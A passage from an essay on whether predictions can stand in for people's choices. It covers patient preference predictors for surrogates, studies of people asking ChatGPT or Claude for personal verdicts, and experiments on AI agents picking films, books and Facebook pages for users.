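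Surrogates disagree about which standard to use. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. This would give surrogates the right to decide however well they predict.

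The two readings of preference give different results for S. If she no longer feels anything, a hedonist has to say that continuing the feeding is neither better nor worse for her now. Someone who thinks that satisfying her preferences makes her life go better can say that she is better off if her doctors follow her wishes, even though she will never know.

### Asking a language model to decide

People who can decide for themselves also hand judgments over to software. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask a language model for a verdict on a subjective personal question. They say a person treats the model as an oracle when she asks what her fitness goals should be, but not when she asks for ways to identify them. They also count it as oracle use when someone asks the model to interpret another person's behaviour, judge whether someone was in the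 wrong, or write a personal message from scratch.

The researchers recruited 52 people who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and analysed 140,834 of their messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Across three-month periods, the share of oracle requests had a correlation of 0.80 with time, which shows that the share rose consistently but doesn't show how much it rose. A larger public dataset, covering February 2023 to May 2024, gave weaker support. Requests for interpretation and for judgment both grew relative to other personal questions, but only requests for interpretation grew as a share of all messages.

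Shown eight kinds of request, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly picked the one they made most often, when random guessing would have produced six or seven. Some mismatches may be errors by the language model that sorted the messages, since it agreed with human judges only a little over 70% of the time. But the participants' mistakes mostly went in one direction. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to make a decision fourth, when it was the most common request.

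After seeing a report on their own messages, 35 participants expressed surprise and 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts. One wondered whether they were giving away their autonomy to ChatGPT. When asked about their use of AI in general, 23 said they used it more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they would like. The report may have encouraged dissatisfaction by giving oracle requests the unflattering label "Tell me what to think or do".

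A person who asks a model for a verdict keeps the right to decide, because she can ignore the answer. Asking may even be a sensible use of that right if the model knows more than she does. This defence is weaker if she hasn't noticed how often she asks, and people do seem to treat AI differently from other advisers. In an experiment with 520 people facing a personal decision, 20.0% of messages asked for a verdict when people knew they were talking to an AI, compared with 11.1% when they thought they were talking to another participant. They were talking to a language model in both cases, but it imitated a human in the second, so its style may explain some of the difference.

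Developers who train on preference labels may encourage the habit. Cheng and colleagues had 200 people compare answers that gave a verdict with answers that left more of the thinking to the user. People preferred the verdicts, but they chose the answers that left them more of the thinking when the researchers asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

### Conventional choices

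An AI agent can make choices for people as well as advise them. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School warns that language models make people's decisions more alike because they predict whatever is most likely, which is by definition average.

The warning is based on *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), whose findings are more complicated. For each of 1,000 users, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages the user already followed. When it had no information about the user, the pages it chose were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than a random pick. When it had a description of the user, the difference was only 0.08, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics.

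A random pick is an odd standard here. If Ruth loves ten of the pages she follows and barely glances at the other ninety, an agent that always picked her favourites would also narrow her range.

A second experiment compared agents with what people actually chose. Each of 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents then picked the same number for them. Here are the differences from the people's own choices, in standard deviations:

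| | Agent that knew nothing about the person | Agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | 2.20 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Variety of topics | 0.29 higher | No significant difference |
| Variety of psychological appeal | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

Matz's warning about conventional choices therefore fits generic agents much better than personalised ones, which in this experiment chose less popular items than people did. But people with more unusual tastes generally didn't get more unusual choices from their personalised agents, except when the agents could see what those people had already chosen in the same domain. So the less popular choices don't show that the agents captured what was distinctive about each person.

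Neither experiment measured enjoyment, so we don't know whether anyone would have been worse off with the agent's choices. Ruth might like the popular film more than the obscure one she would have picked. A narrow range could still leave her worse off later, because an agent that has stopped offering her war films will never detect that she has started to like them.

### What people still have to supply

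On the evidential reading, Ruth's forecasts lose value as the model improves, except when she has information the model lacks. Her reports of how the films felt keep their value, because both her forecasts and the model's are checked against them. Without those reports, nobody could have discovered that the model predicted better than she did, and nobody would notice if her tastes changed and it stopped doing so. Software that detected enjoyment from her face or heart rate would still depend on reports, because its developers would have to check its readings against what people say they feel.

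She wouldn't have to report on every film. If the model is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 pairs will usually estimate its accuracy to within 8 percentage points, and 400 pairs to within 4. But she would have to watch both films in each pair and rate them before hearing the prediction, so that it couldn't influence her ratings, as the stranger's rating may have influenced people on the speed dates.

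It is harder to test a model against people's own reports when they also ask it for advice about themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot why she is unhappy at work may adopt its answer and later report it as her own view. If a developer then scores the chatbot against her report, the chatbot's own answer will be counted as evidence that it was right. And if welfare includes more than feelings, people also have to work out what else a measure of it should include.

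If people's choices define what is good for them, a prediction can stand in for a choice only until the person chooses. Suppose a model has correctly predicted Ruth's last 999 choices and now predicts that she will pick a comedy, but she picks a war film. On this view, the model was wrong, and its record is no reason to think that the comedy would have been better for her.

A model has a larger role under the informed version. It might predict that Ruth would want the comedy if she knew the war film was dubbed, and it could be right even while she is reaching for the war film. But we would check that prediction by telling her about the dubbing and seeing what she picks, so her own answer is still the standard.

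S can't answer, so a prediction may be the best anyone can offer her. If she regained the capacity to decide and asked for the feeding to stop, her doctors should stop it, even if a predictor had given a 95% chance that she would want the feeding. Her right to decide would be enough reason on either reading. Her informed answer would also settle which option was better for her, but only on the constitutive reading.
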